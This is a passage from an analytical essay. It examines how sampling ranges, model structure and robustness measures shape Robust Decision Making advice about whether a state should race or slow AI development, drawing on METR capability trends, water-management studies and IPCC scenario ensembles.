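| Dangerous rivals reciprocate most (r = h) | 0.167 | 100% | All four |

Worst-case loss and minimax regret depend entirely on where the ranges end, even though they ignore how the futures are distributed within them. If r can be as low as 0, slowing has the smaller maximum regret when the top of h's range is below 0.6, and the smaller worst-case loss when it is below 0.3.

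Fixing a number, as the worked model does with the 0.3, gives it a range of zero width. In a well-known case from climate economics, the Stern Review, a British government report of 2006, recommended strong early action against global warming. Quiggin (2006) points out in *Sensitivity analysis* that the crucial parameter is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which people discount costs and benefits just because they lie in the future. Stern chose a value near zero, only enough to allow for the possibility that nobody will be alive then. At 0.1 per cent a year, a harm a century away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, and at 2 per cent it keeps about 14 per cent. Varying the rate shows how much depends on it, but measuring the climate cannot settle how far to vary it, because the disagreement is largely ethical. The same is true of h, since two officials could agree on everything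 a rival would do after winning and still disagree about how bad that would be.

Many analysts do not properly explore even the ranges they have chosen. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed highly cited papers from several disciplines and found that 42 per cent failed this elementary requirement. It criticizes the common practice of moving along "one-dimensional corridors", which leaves most of the space unexplored. The sampling methods used in RDM largely fix this problem, but they can't show whether the modeler chose the right space to sample.

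### An old problem with equal chances

Spreading runs evenly seems fair because it appears to favor no value. The principle of indifference, also known as the principle of insufficient reason, turns this intuition into a rule that possibilities get equal probabilities if you have no more reason to expect one than another. The rule works well enough for a die, whose six faces are the obvious possibilities. For a quantity that varies continuously, the rule's answer depends on how you describe the quantity.

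The two inspections show why. Someone who treats all values of r as equally likely puts the probability that r is below 0.5 at 50 per cent. Someone who treats all values of q as equally likely puts it at 71 per cent, because r is q², which is below 0.5 whenever q is below 0.71. A person who knows nothing about the rival or the inspections has as much reason to make one assumption as the other, but can't make both.

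The analyst may have a good reason to prefer one description. If past treaties provide evidence about how often single inspections succeed, it makes sense to work with q. But the analyst is then using evidence to judge what is likely. That judgment is a legitimate prior, and the study should state it as one.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) finds the principle of indifference in Starr's domain criterion, which influenced RDM. Starr objected to the equal-weights rule because its verdict depended too much on one particular set of probabilities. He proposed considering every possible set of probabilities and choosing the strategy that does best under the largest share of them. But he measured that share by giving all the sets equal weight, which applies the principle of indifference one level up. The worked model shows that the extra level doesn't help. Because r is itself a probability,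 the 66 per cent already counts probability assignments for the rival's behavior, and it still fell to 53 per cent when the analyst described the same range in terms of q.

### Which trend should set the range?

The difficulty is just as great with real data about AI. A race model in which danger depends on how fast the technology improves, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, needs a range for that speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a much-cited measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. It is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

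If these rates continued for three years, the horizon would grow by factors of about 48, 330 and 5,050. The largest factor is about a hundred times the smallest, and the projections differ only in the start date chosen for measuring the trend.

An analyst might let the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days and ask how often the horizon grows more than a thousandfold in three years. This happens in 20 per cent of runs if they are spread evenly over the doubling time in days, 35 per cent if they are spread evenly over the number of doublings per year, and 81 per cent if they are spread evenly over the three-year growth factor. All three designs have the same end points, so a reader given only the end points could not tell which one the analyst had used.

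The end points are uncertain too. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. When it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which makes growth over three years nearly five times as large. The confidence interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to three-year growth of about 1,200-fold at the fast end and 110-fold at the slow end. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and that most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with answers that a computer can check.

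The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that is consistent across tasks moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope.

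Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem of scale like the one with r and q. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Runs spaced evenly on a log scale of human time are therefore not spaced evenly in difficulty.

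More recent evidence suggests that the range should be wider in both directions. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some of the work but were weaker where it called for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, for example, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the horizon for real research work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

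At the fast end, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that the AI developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

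Neither Naam's argument nor the Anthropic estimate converts neatly into a doubling time in days. But an analyst who treated 89 and 196 days as hard limits would rule out both a marked slowdown and a further acceleration without arguing against either.

### Does the design change the ranking?

The scores depend on the design, but this would matter less if the strategies ranked the same under every design. Two water management studies, published within months of each other, seem to disagree about whether the ranking changes.

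Planners often call an analysis "scenario-neutral" if it covers a range of conditions without judging how likely they are. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) compared four experimental designs for the Upper Colorado River basin, where hundreds of water-rights holders compete for a limited supply. One design sampled water conditions around the recent historical record, one used climate projections, one used reconstructions of the distant past, and one sampled evenly over a space wide enough to hold the other three.

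The designs gave different results for which factors mattered most and how users ranked for robustness. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, described the differences as potentially stark, both in how shortages were distributed among users and in which factors planners should monitor.

The disagreement about factors comes partly from how their importance is calculated. Quinn and colleagues used variance-based sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in the results comes from each factor. A factor with a narrower range varies less and so tends to account for less of that variation. In the original worked model, r and h each explain 43 per cent of the variation in the loss from slowing, and their interaction explains the rest. If h runs only from 0.5 to 1, r explains 87 per cent and h only 10. An analyst would then advise the state to focus on learning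 the rival's intentions and worry much less about what the rival would do with a victory. This advice would come from the choice of range, without any new evidence about the rival.

The widest of the four designs was not neutral either. Sampling a large space evenly and independently can produce combinations of conditions that neither historical records nor climate models support, and those combinations count as much as any others. Widening a range makes it less likely that something important is left out, but it also changes the weight of everything already in the range.

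McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) reached a more comforting result in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*. They used the Lake Problem, a hypothetical case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Too much pollution can push the lake past a tipping point, but cutting it costs money. Five inputs are uncertain, including how fast the lake cleans itself. They generated 18,000 scenarios in 300 sets. Some sets covered the possible input values evenly, some clustered around four distinct futures, and some ran along a line from good conditions to bad. They scored 4,611 pollution policies on 11 robustness measures.

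The choice of scenarios usually changed the robustness scores by more than 10 per cent. But for most measures it hardly changed how the policies ranked, and using more scenarios per set made little difference. The exceptions included measures based on the shape of the distribution of results, such as its skew. The best-case measure also gave unstable rankings for reliability, because almost every policy kept the lake clean all the time in some favorable scenario, so nearly all tied.

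The contrast with the Colorado study probably has several causes. McPhail and colleagues kept the range of every input fixed and changed only how the scenarios were distributed within it, while Quinn and colleagues' designs covered different conditions. McPhail and colleagues also ranked policies for a single lake, so a harsh set of scenarios tends to lower all the scores without changing their order. Quinn and colleagues ranked water users, who have different rights in different places, so a drier set of futures can hurt one user far more than another. AI race strategies seem closer to the water users, because in the worked model a more hostile rival doesn't change the loss from racing but makes the loss from slowing much larger.

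The lake result is also less reassuring for a decision than it first appears. McPhail and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two scenario sets put every pair of policies in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The 4,611 policies form over ten million pairs, many of them presumably easy to order. A tau of 0.9 would still leave about half a million pairs reversed, and a decision-maker cares mostly about the few policies at the top. The worked model has only one pair, so its ranking either stays the same or reverses. McPhail and colleagues also expect their specific results to be particular to the case.

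They also cite an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. A similar result would be unsurprising in a race model, since being able to adapt helps little if the analyst has left out the futures in which anyone would want to change course.

### Are there probabilities hidden in robustness?

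The critique so far concerns how analysts apply the method, but Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robustness makes sense without probabilities at all. Advocates of RDM worry that a policy which is best under one best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. Mogensen and Thorstad share the worry, but they point out that it can't require a policy to be best under every set of probabilities the evidence allows, because hardly any policy would qualify. It also doesn't fit rules that use only the most pessimistic set, or only the two extremes, since such rules ignore everything in between. The worry must be that a policy does badly under too many of the sets the evidence allows.

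But there are infinitely many of these sets, so an analyst can't simply count them and needs a measure that gives each group of them a size. Such a measure looks much like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad then apply an objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. If people assign probabilities to different probabilities, they can average them into a single figure, which is what deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

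In the worked model, giving equal weight to every value of r from 0 to 1 amounts to assuming a one-in-two chance that the rival reciprocates. If the analyst rewrites r as q² and gives equal weight to every value of q instead, the assumed chance becomes one in three. An analyst who averages in order to avoid estimating the rival's behavior therefore still supplies an estimate, which depends on whether the model is written in terms of r or q.

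Mogensen and Thorstad offer RDM's advocates a defense against the charge of "smuggling in probabilities via the back door". Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the right response is an equally vague opinion, represented by a set of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. Weights on the members of such a set would not be probabilities, because a probability measures how likely something is to be true, and no member of the set could be the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this defense will persuade everyone. RDM's own literature often describes probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. More seriously, RDM studies usually count futures, and they think the charge is harder to evade there because exactly one future will turn out to be true.

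They also compare the weights to votes. Each set of probabilities votes for every strategy it makes acceptable, and the strategy with the most votes wins. This gives RDM a reason to count the futures in which a strategy does acceptably well rather than those in which it does best, because similar strategies can split the vote for best. When the last section added the inspection agreement, the share of futures in which slowing was the best choice fell from 66 to 33 per cent, although slowing itself hadn't changed. But the result still depends on which voters are included. In the worked model, the choice between sampling r and sampling q determines how many voters are pessimistic about the rival.

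The argument seems right about scores that add up futures, which are especially hard to defend in the design with two required inspections. There, slowing wins in 53 per cent of the futures but has the higher average loss. If the weights express how likely the futures are, someone who wants to minimize expected loss should go by the average and race. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the 53 per cent figure should matter.

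Some findings of an exploratory study don't depend on hidden probabilities. If one strategy beats another in every future, as slowing does when r = h, it is the better choice however likely each future is. Finding a future in which a strategy fails doesn't require probabilities either. Both kinds of finding still depend on the chosen range.

### Can analysts avoid choosing the weights?

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who set out the RDM procedure at RAND in 2003, suggested exploring an ensemble of plausible probability distributions in the same way as an ensemble of futures. The seven designs in the table can serve as a crude version. Slowing has the lower average loss in four of them and racing in the other three, so people who consider all seven plausible should conclude that average loss doesn't settle the choice. Reporting this split is more honest than reporting 0.25 alone. But a lower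 loss in four designs out of seven doesn't make slowing robust, since that count depends on which designs are in the table. Sets of distributions therefore work best when every distribution leads to the same conclusion, and analysts can make that more likely by choosing a narrow set.

Modelers can also vary the experimental design itself. Reed, in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, accepts that there is no strictly neutral way to explore a deeply uncertain problem, and concludes that the logic of exploratory modeling should extend to its designs. Eos reports that Quinn and colleagues similarly recommend that planners consider numerous competing hypotheses. Somebody still has to choose the designs, but this need not lead to an endless series of choices about how to choose, because designs can be based on evidence already in use. Each of the first three Colorado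 designs drew on a body of evidence that hydrologists already used, and comparing them showed which conclusions depended on the choice of design. A study of AI races could use the various METR trends and Naam's data from inside OpenAI in the same way. There is less evidence about a rival's willingness to reciprocate, so the competing designs for that would have to come from people who disagree about it.

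An analyst can often try a new design by reweighting stored runs instead of running the model again, as long as the design stays within the old ranges. A design that extends beyond those ranges requires new runs.

The most convincing reply is to report the conditions under which the choice changes, and leave out the share of futures in which slowing is the better choice. That share ranges from 42 to 100 per cent across the seven designs, but all of them have the same boundary between racing and slowing, (1 − r)h = 0.3. Someone who expects the most dangerous rivals to be the least cooperative can look at that part of the boundary without accepting anyone else's view about how the factors are correlated.

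Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RAND study that did something similar with probabilities. Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. They chose 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a space too large to search in full. Then they mapped how the better policy depended on the probability that climate change would do severe damage and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large, and readers could use the map to see which policy was better given their own beliefs.

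Such a map still depends partly on the analyst's weights. Robalino and Lempert varied only the five most important factors and held the others at their mean values. The last section's critical probability, above which racing becomes the better choice, also depends on how the analyst weights the futures. For the box with r below 0.5 and h above 0.5 it was 37 per cent, but it falls to 28 per cent if the analyst spreads q evenly instead of r. Without any assumption about how the futures are distributed inside and outside the box, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Analysts can reduce this dependence by using smaller boxes, within which the losses differ less, or by reporting the critical probability under several designs.

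The boundary contains no such weights, but an analyst can see only the part inside the ranges. The official whose range for h started at 0.5 would never find out that, when h is below 0.3, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

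## Do the choice of models and the test of robustness bring them back as well?

The boundary between racing and slowing moves when the analyst changes the equations, although it did not move when the analyst changed the sampling. In the worked model so far, the loss from racing is 0.3 whatever the rival is like. That may be too low, because a rival that was already unwilling to slow down might respond to a race by dropping its own precautions. If this adds 0.5(1 − r) to the loss from racing, that loss ranges from 0.3 against a rival certain to reciprocate to 0.8 against one certain not to. The loss from slowing is still (1 − r)h.

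With r and h spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, slowing does better in 95 per cent of futures, up from 66. Racing's average loss rises to 0.55, against 0.25 for slowing. Slowing is now the better choice under minimax regret, because its greatest regret falls from 0.7 to 0.2 while racing's rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Racing is still better only under the worst-case rule, since its greatest loss is 0.8 and slowing's is 1.

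The two strategies are now equally bad when (1 − r)(h − 0.5) = 0.3. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (h = 1), slowing is better only if r is above 0.4, compared with 0.7 before. If h is below 0.8, slowing is better whatever the rival does. An official who puts r at 0.5 and h at 1 should therefore race under the first form of the model and slow under the second.

The short rule from scenario discovery applies even less well to the second form. Slowing failed in 98 per cent of the futures with r below 0.5 and h above 0.5 in the first form, but it fails in only 19 per cent of them in the second.

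The effect could also go the other way. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows it is far behind competes less, so a fast start might persuade an unwilling rival to give up, although laggards in the laboratory experiment were more inclined to take risks. To cover both possibilities, write the loss from racing as 0.3 + k(1 − r), where k is positive if racing provokes an unwilling rival and negative if it discourages one:

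| Effect of racing on an unwilling rival | k | Racing's average loss (slowing's is 0.25) | Futures in which slowing wins | r needed for slowing at h = 1 | Measures that favor slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages it | −0.2 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.75 | Share |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 66% | 0.70 | Average, share |
| Provokes it | 0.5 | 0.55 | 95% | 0.40 | Regret, average, share |

An analyst who has thought of provocation can vary k like any other factor and report where the advice changes. Slowing is the better choice by the average once k is above −0.1, by minimax regret once it is above 0.2, and by the worst-case rule only once it is above 0.7. This is probably the best way to handle a structural choice, but it covers only one. In the formula, provocation still grows in a straight line and the rivals never get a second move. Changing either assumption would require different equations,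 and there is no natural list of equations to try.

### What does agreement among models prove?

Since nobody can try every model structure, analysts often look for results on which several models agree. That the inspection agreement does best seems to be one such result. Its average loss of 0.175 is the lowest of the three strategies in every row of the table, and in the version with provocation the agreement does better than racing in every future.

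But all three versions assume that inspections halve the chance that the rival keeps racing. If inspections don't change a rival's behavior, all three are wrong, and their agreement is no evidence that inspections work.

Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for decades under the name of robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins started the discussion in 1966 by suggesting that modelers treat one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

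Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models settles a question only if somebody knows that one of them is true. If every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the common result may come from a mistake they all share. The dispute is therefore about whether the models are "independent," as Levins called them.

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that five models each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If the models err independently and all five answer yes, the chance that yes is correct is nearly 99 per cent. If they always err together, the chance is 70 per cent, the same as with one model.

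Even a small risk of a common error can greatly weaken the evidence from agreement among models. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a shared assumption makes every model answer yes, whatever the truth is. If five models all answer yes, the probability that they are right is 71 per cent. With ten, it falls to 56 per cent, because ten fallible models would rarely all agree without the shared assumption, so their agreement suggests that the assumption produced it.

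Wendy Parker applied the question to climate models in 2011. She considered several arguments for trusting a prediction because the models agree on it, including a Bayesian argument and one based on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem shows that a majority of independent and fairly reliable voters is more reliable than any one of them. She concluded that scientists could not show that the climate models of the time met the conditions these arguments require. She still thought there were other good grounds for expecting a warmer world.

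Elisabeth Lloyd gave a more favorable account, in which agreement among models counts as evidence when they share a causal core that has independent support. Greenhouse-gas models, for example, share the physics of how those gases trap heat, which scientists can test separately. The models also reproduce twentieth-century warming. Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, argues that Parker and Lloyd answer different questions, since Parker asks whether agreement alone makes a prediction more likely to be true, while Lloyd asks whether the assumptions and record of a family of models justify trusting it.

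Gluck illustrates the difference with election forecasts. Three economic models that differ only in how much weight they give to the last quarter's growth will almost inevitably predict the same winner, so their agreement means little. It would mean more if one model used the economy, another the candidates' popularity and a third their policies. But someone who wanted to forecast later elections would also need to know which of these factors influence voters, and a diverse collection of models doesn't provide that knowledge.

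AI race models do badly by both standards. They mostly fail Lloyd's because they have no tested physics at their core and no record of successful predictions. Parker's standard requires a collection broad enough to contain at least one adequate model. Gluck points out that nobody can draw the boundary around all the plausible climate models, so nobody can know whether a collection spans them. The same is surely true of race models.

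### How a large collection can be narrow

Climate policy research has a collection of scenarios that grew without a plan. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gathers long-term emission scenarios from modeling teams around the world. Most come from integrated assessment models, programs that connect the economy, energy and land use with the climate.

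*Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) traces how the IPCC's collection of scenarios lost its design. The IPCC commissioned 40 scenarios for a report in 2000 to cover a wide variety of emission paths. Participants at a 2005 workshop worried that the IPCC would have a conflict of interest if it both created and assessed scenarios. The IPCC later stopped commissioning them and accepted whatever teams submitted, as long as each scenario reported certain basic quantities and fitted the historical record. It saw this as a way to stay neutral between policies.

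For the sixth assessment, published in 2022, teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed the check. They came from only about two dozen models, some of which took design choices from the same source. The IPCC set no limit on submissions per model, so a few families of models supplied far more scenarios than others. Around 90 per cent of the scenarios also started from the same "middle-of-the-road" story about population, income and cities. The middle half of them clustered around a world population of slightly above 9 billion in 2100, while the United Nations' median projection for that year was nearly 11 billion.

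Nappo attributes part of this imbalance to modelers' belief that the middle story is the most plausible. Another part is probably a selection effect. A model that starts from a world of regional conflict has more trouble finding any path to a strict temperature target, and a team that finds no path has nothing to submit. The database therefore underrepresents the worlds in which the target is hardest to meet. Nappo concludes that the average scenario and the spread around it have no probabilistic meaning. The IPCC declined to choose, so the teams with the time and money to run the most scenarios determined the weights.

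Some conclusions are more reliable than others. In the 2022 database, emissions peaked by 2025 in every scenario that reached the 1.5 °C target. Nappo thinks this finding holds up because many teams had looked for realistic paths with delayed action and none had found a later peak that worked. Advice about how to cut emissions is less reliable, because a strategy that needs heavy investment and close international cooperation, such as nuclear power, might backfire in the conflict-ridden worlds that the database mostly leaves out. Agreement among modelers seems to deserve more trust when they have tried to disprove a result than when they have only reproduced it.

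One remedy is to give near-duplicate scenarios less weight. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) multiplies scores for a scenario's relevance to the question and its quality, then divides by a measure of how many similar scenarios the database contains. It judges similarity from quantities such as emissions, economic output, carbon prices and energy sources.

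They applied the method to 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. Correcting for similarity moved the median year in which all greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero from 2098 to 2088, but moved the median year for carbon dioxide alone by less than one year. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero for all greenhouse gases this century, so the median scenario was almost the last of those 50 to do so, and a modest change in the weights could move it a long way. Among the 50 alone, the median moved by only three years, from 2071 to 2068.

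The correction is also fairly weak. An index of how far a few models dominate the collection fell by 8 to 9 per cent. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose the weights, that interested parties could pick them to suit a preferred story, and that no weighting can fill a gap in the collection. Two nearly identical results from different models may not be duplicates, since the second can confirm the first. Giving unusual scenarios more weight can also reward people for submitting unrealistic ones.

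The worked model has the same problem on a small scale, because counting models sets a prior just as counting futures does. Suppose a collection contains ten race models, nine without provocation and one with k = 0.5. Averaging their losses equally amounts to setting k at 0.05, and slowing then needs r above 0.68 when h is 1. If the analyst instead treats the nine as one model and weights the two kinds equally, k becomes 0.25 and the threshold drops to 0.6. At r = 0.65, this changes the official's advice from not slowing to slowing, although nobody has learned anything new about the rival.

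### What AI race models have in common

Published race models are less independent than their number suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues, including Trager, kept most of the Armstrong model, and Trager also co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Fudenberg and Koh wrote both of the papers on firms that can pace or stop. This overlap makes agreement among the models less informative, but disagreement can be more informative because fewer differences between them could explain it.

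The models also share assumptions that comparing them doesn't test. Nearly all of them treat each competitor as a single decision-maker with settled goals. A real company has executives, investors and safety staff who want different things, and a government may be unable to control its own companies. In the worked model, r combines all of this into one number. A treaty could fail because a rival government that sincerely wants to slow down can't make its developers comply, and inspections designed to detect bad faith might do little to prevent that.

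Most of the models also assume that competitors understand the game well enough to choose their best response to one another. The model by Han and colleagues is a partial exception, since developers in it tend to copy whatever has worked for others. Competitors usually also know the true odds of disaster, or at least the formula for them. Real developers disagree sharply about those odds, and an optimist may race for reasons unrelated to enmity.

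The models also commonly assume a single finish line, although the near-ties in the Intelligence Rising exercises are evidence against it. Fudenberg and Koh come closest to dropping this assumption, because the firms in their model can keep earning profits at the same time.

Perhaps the most basic assumption these models share is that safety precautions slow development. This is part of what makes them race models, and it is often true. But if customers or regulators rejected systems they couldn't trust, some precautions would help a company win. If every model in a collection has the same trade-off, an analyst can't tell how much of the danger comes from it. Adding one model without the trade-off would teach the analyst more than adding five more variants of the Armstrong model.

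### Should AI risk modelers combine their models?

The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* brought together 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They focused on misuse and loss of control rather than races specifically, but they faced the same question about structure. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus that the field should expect to need many models and treat this as an advantage.

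They give two reasons. The first is that different questions need different models, since a model built to judge whether a system has crossed a danger threshold may be a poor guide to which precautions work best. The second is that comparing models with different assumptions is informative, because people can be more confident in estimates that converge, and analysts can look for the assumption responsible when estimates diverge. Jackson and colleagues add that models that disagree on the size of a risk can still be useful if they rank the possible interventions in the same order.

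That last suggestion suits race models because their numbers are mostly invented. In the table above, the inspection agreement has the lowest average loss in all three versions, but the ranking of racing and slowing reverses when racing discourages the rival. An analyst could reasonably report that the agreement's first place is stable and that the choice between racing and slowing is open, with the warning that all three versions make the same assumption about inspections.

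Jackson and colleagues also discuss Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it predicts. This has worked in weather forecasting, where forecasters can check predictions against the weather. They admit that catastrophic AI risk offers no such check, since the models exist to help prevent the events that would test them. Without a record of predictions, the weights are a prior over model structures that somebody has to set by judging which model is more believable, and the name "Bayesian model averaging" makes that prior sound more scientific than it is.

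The paper acknowledges other difficulties. Nobody has settled how to combine results from different kinds of models or how to explain their disagreements to policymakers. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although AI capabilities tend to rise together. Modeling the links properly takes much more work as inputs are added, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that, without agreed standards for checking models, the field could combine approaches and data into "risk models of dubious value".

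Some of the paper's practical proposals would also make models less independent of one another. It considers building models from shared parts, which would save effort and make the models easier to compare, but any error in a shared part would be copied into every model that uses it. It also proposes using language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues recognize that such estimates reflect the language models' training data and that using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI is somewhat circular. If several teams took their estimates from similar language models, their results might agree for that reason alone.

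### Why robustness measures disagree

After settling on the models, the analyst still has to choose a robustness measure, and the four measures split two against two over the original worked model. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains such splits by breaking every measure into three choices. The analyst decides whether to use raw performance, regret, or pass or fail; which futures to count; and how to combine the results into one score.

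Two robustness measures tend to rank a pair of strategies the same way if the measures involve similar choices at these steps, or if one strategy does better than the other fairly consistently across the futures. The rankings may differ when the measures involve different choices and how the strategies compare varies from future to future. Slowing and racing are an example, since slowing does better in most futures and much worse in a few.

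McPhail and colleagues tested this explanation on three cases. One was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 building plans and 125 scenarios. Another was Lake Como in Italy, with 19 rules for releasing water and 28 climate scenarios. The third was the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 flood-protection plans and 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of measures, they calculated the share of all pairs of plans that both measures put in the same order:

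| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
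| Equal weights and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

The familiar measures agree more often than the worked model might suggest. Outside Adelaide, the worst case, minimax regret and equal weights put at least 89 per cent of pairs in the same order. Agreement was lower for Adelaide because many plans there failed completely in their worst scenario, so the worst-case rule scored them as equal while other measures could still give them different scores. These ties are less alarming than reversed rankings, but they made the worst-case rule nearly useless for choosing between those plans.

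Peakedness measures how the results cluster, not how good they are, so it unsurprisingly ranks strategies differently from almost every other measure of robustness. Ranking strategies by how little their results vary can even put first a strategy that does equally badly in every future. In the first form of the worked model, racing always loses 0.3, so its result never varies, and the same would be true if it always lost 0.9.

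The high agreement in other fields probably doesn't carry over to AI races. A flood plan that does well in a mild future will often do well in a severe one too, but whether it is better to slow or race depends on what the rival does.

Giuliani and Castelletti had already compared five classic rules on the Lake Como case in *Is robustness really robust?* (2016). The lake's operators have to balance keeping it full for farmers downstream in summer against keeping it low to protect the city of Como from floods. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study found that a measure that doesn't match the decision-maker's preferences can make the system's performance look worse than it is. Other comparisons have been more reassuring. Lempert and Collins found in 2007 that maximizing expected benefit, following the precautionary principle and using a regret-based form of RDM led to similar results.

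### Can the decision-maker choose the measure?

Defenders of RDM can fairly reply that the choice of robustness measure belongs to the decision-maker, because it depends on how cautious they want to be, which is a matter of values. An analyst who explains the options and lets the decision-maker choose hasn't hidden anything.

*Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a procedure. If the decision-maker already has a measure in mind, the analyst uses it. If several seem reasonable, the analyst calculates them all and checks whether the ranking changes. If the decision-maker doesn't know which to use, the analyst works through the three choices behind every measure. The 2018 paper gives examples. A city that must not run out of water has a hard limit, so a pass-or-fail measure makes sense. If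 officials also fear wasting money on a desalination plant that proves unnecessary, regret may be better for comparing costs.

A minister can answer questions like these without knowing game theory. In the original worked model, the question is whether avoiding a rare but terrible outcome is worth a higher average loss. Someone who says yes should race, and someone who says no should slow down. Colleagues can see exactly where they disagree, and the public could reasonably hold an elected official responsible for the answer.

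However, the minister should choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who knows which of the four measures favors which of the two strategies can pick a strategy first and then claim to have chosen the measure on principle.

The reply also covers only some of a measure's assumptions, because every score still depends on the analyst's ranges or on how the futures are spread within them. The 2021 paper acknowledges that robustness measures generally make implicit assumptions about probability. A minister who asks for "the average" because it sounds balanced is also accepting the analyst's weights.

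The reply doesn't work for model structure. Whether racing would provoke a rival is a question about how the rival behaves, and neither a cautious minister nor a bold one is entitled to settle it by preference. A preference for caution doesn't imply an answer either. Under minimax regret, the same attitude to risk leads to racing if racing has no effect on the rival, and to slowing down if racing provokes the rival.

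If the minister chooses the strategy with the lowest maximum regret across all the models, the choice still depends on which models the analyst includes, even when the minister's attitude to risk stays the same. With only the original form, the minister would race, because racing has a maximum regret of 0.3 and slowing has one of 0.7. If the analyst adds the form in which racing provokes the rival, racing's maximum regret rises to 0.8 and the minister would slow. If the analyst also adds the form in which racing discourages the rival, slowing's maximum regret rises to 0.9 and the minister would race again.

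## Can an ensemble cover what nobody thought to include?

The minister in the last example changed course each time the analyst thought of another way the rival might respond to a race. Responses the analyst never thought of didn't affect the choice. People often call such possibilities unknown unknowns, and an ensemble can leave them out in several ways.

The range chosen for a parameter may be too narrow. In the worked model, h goes no higher than 1, which assumes that a rival's victory is no worse than a catastrophe. An official who fears a permanent tyranny more than a catastrophe might set h at 1.5, and slowing would then be better only if r were above 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues similarly left out enmities above 1.

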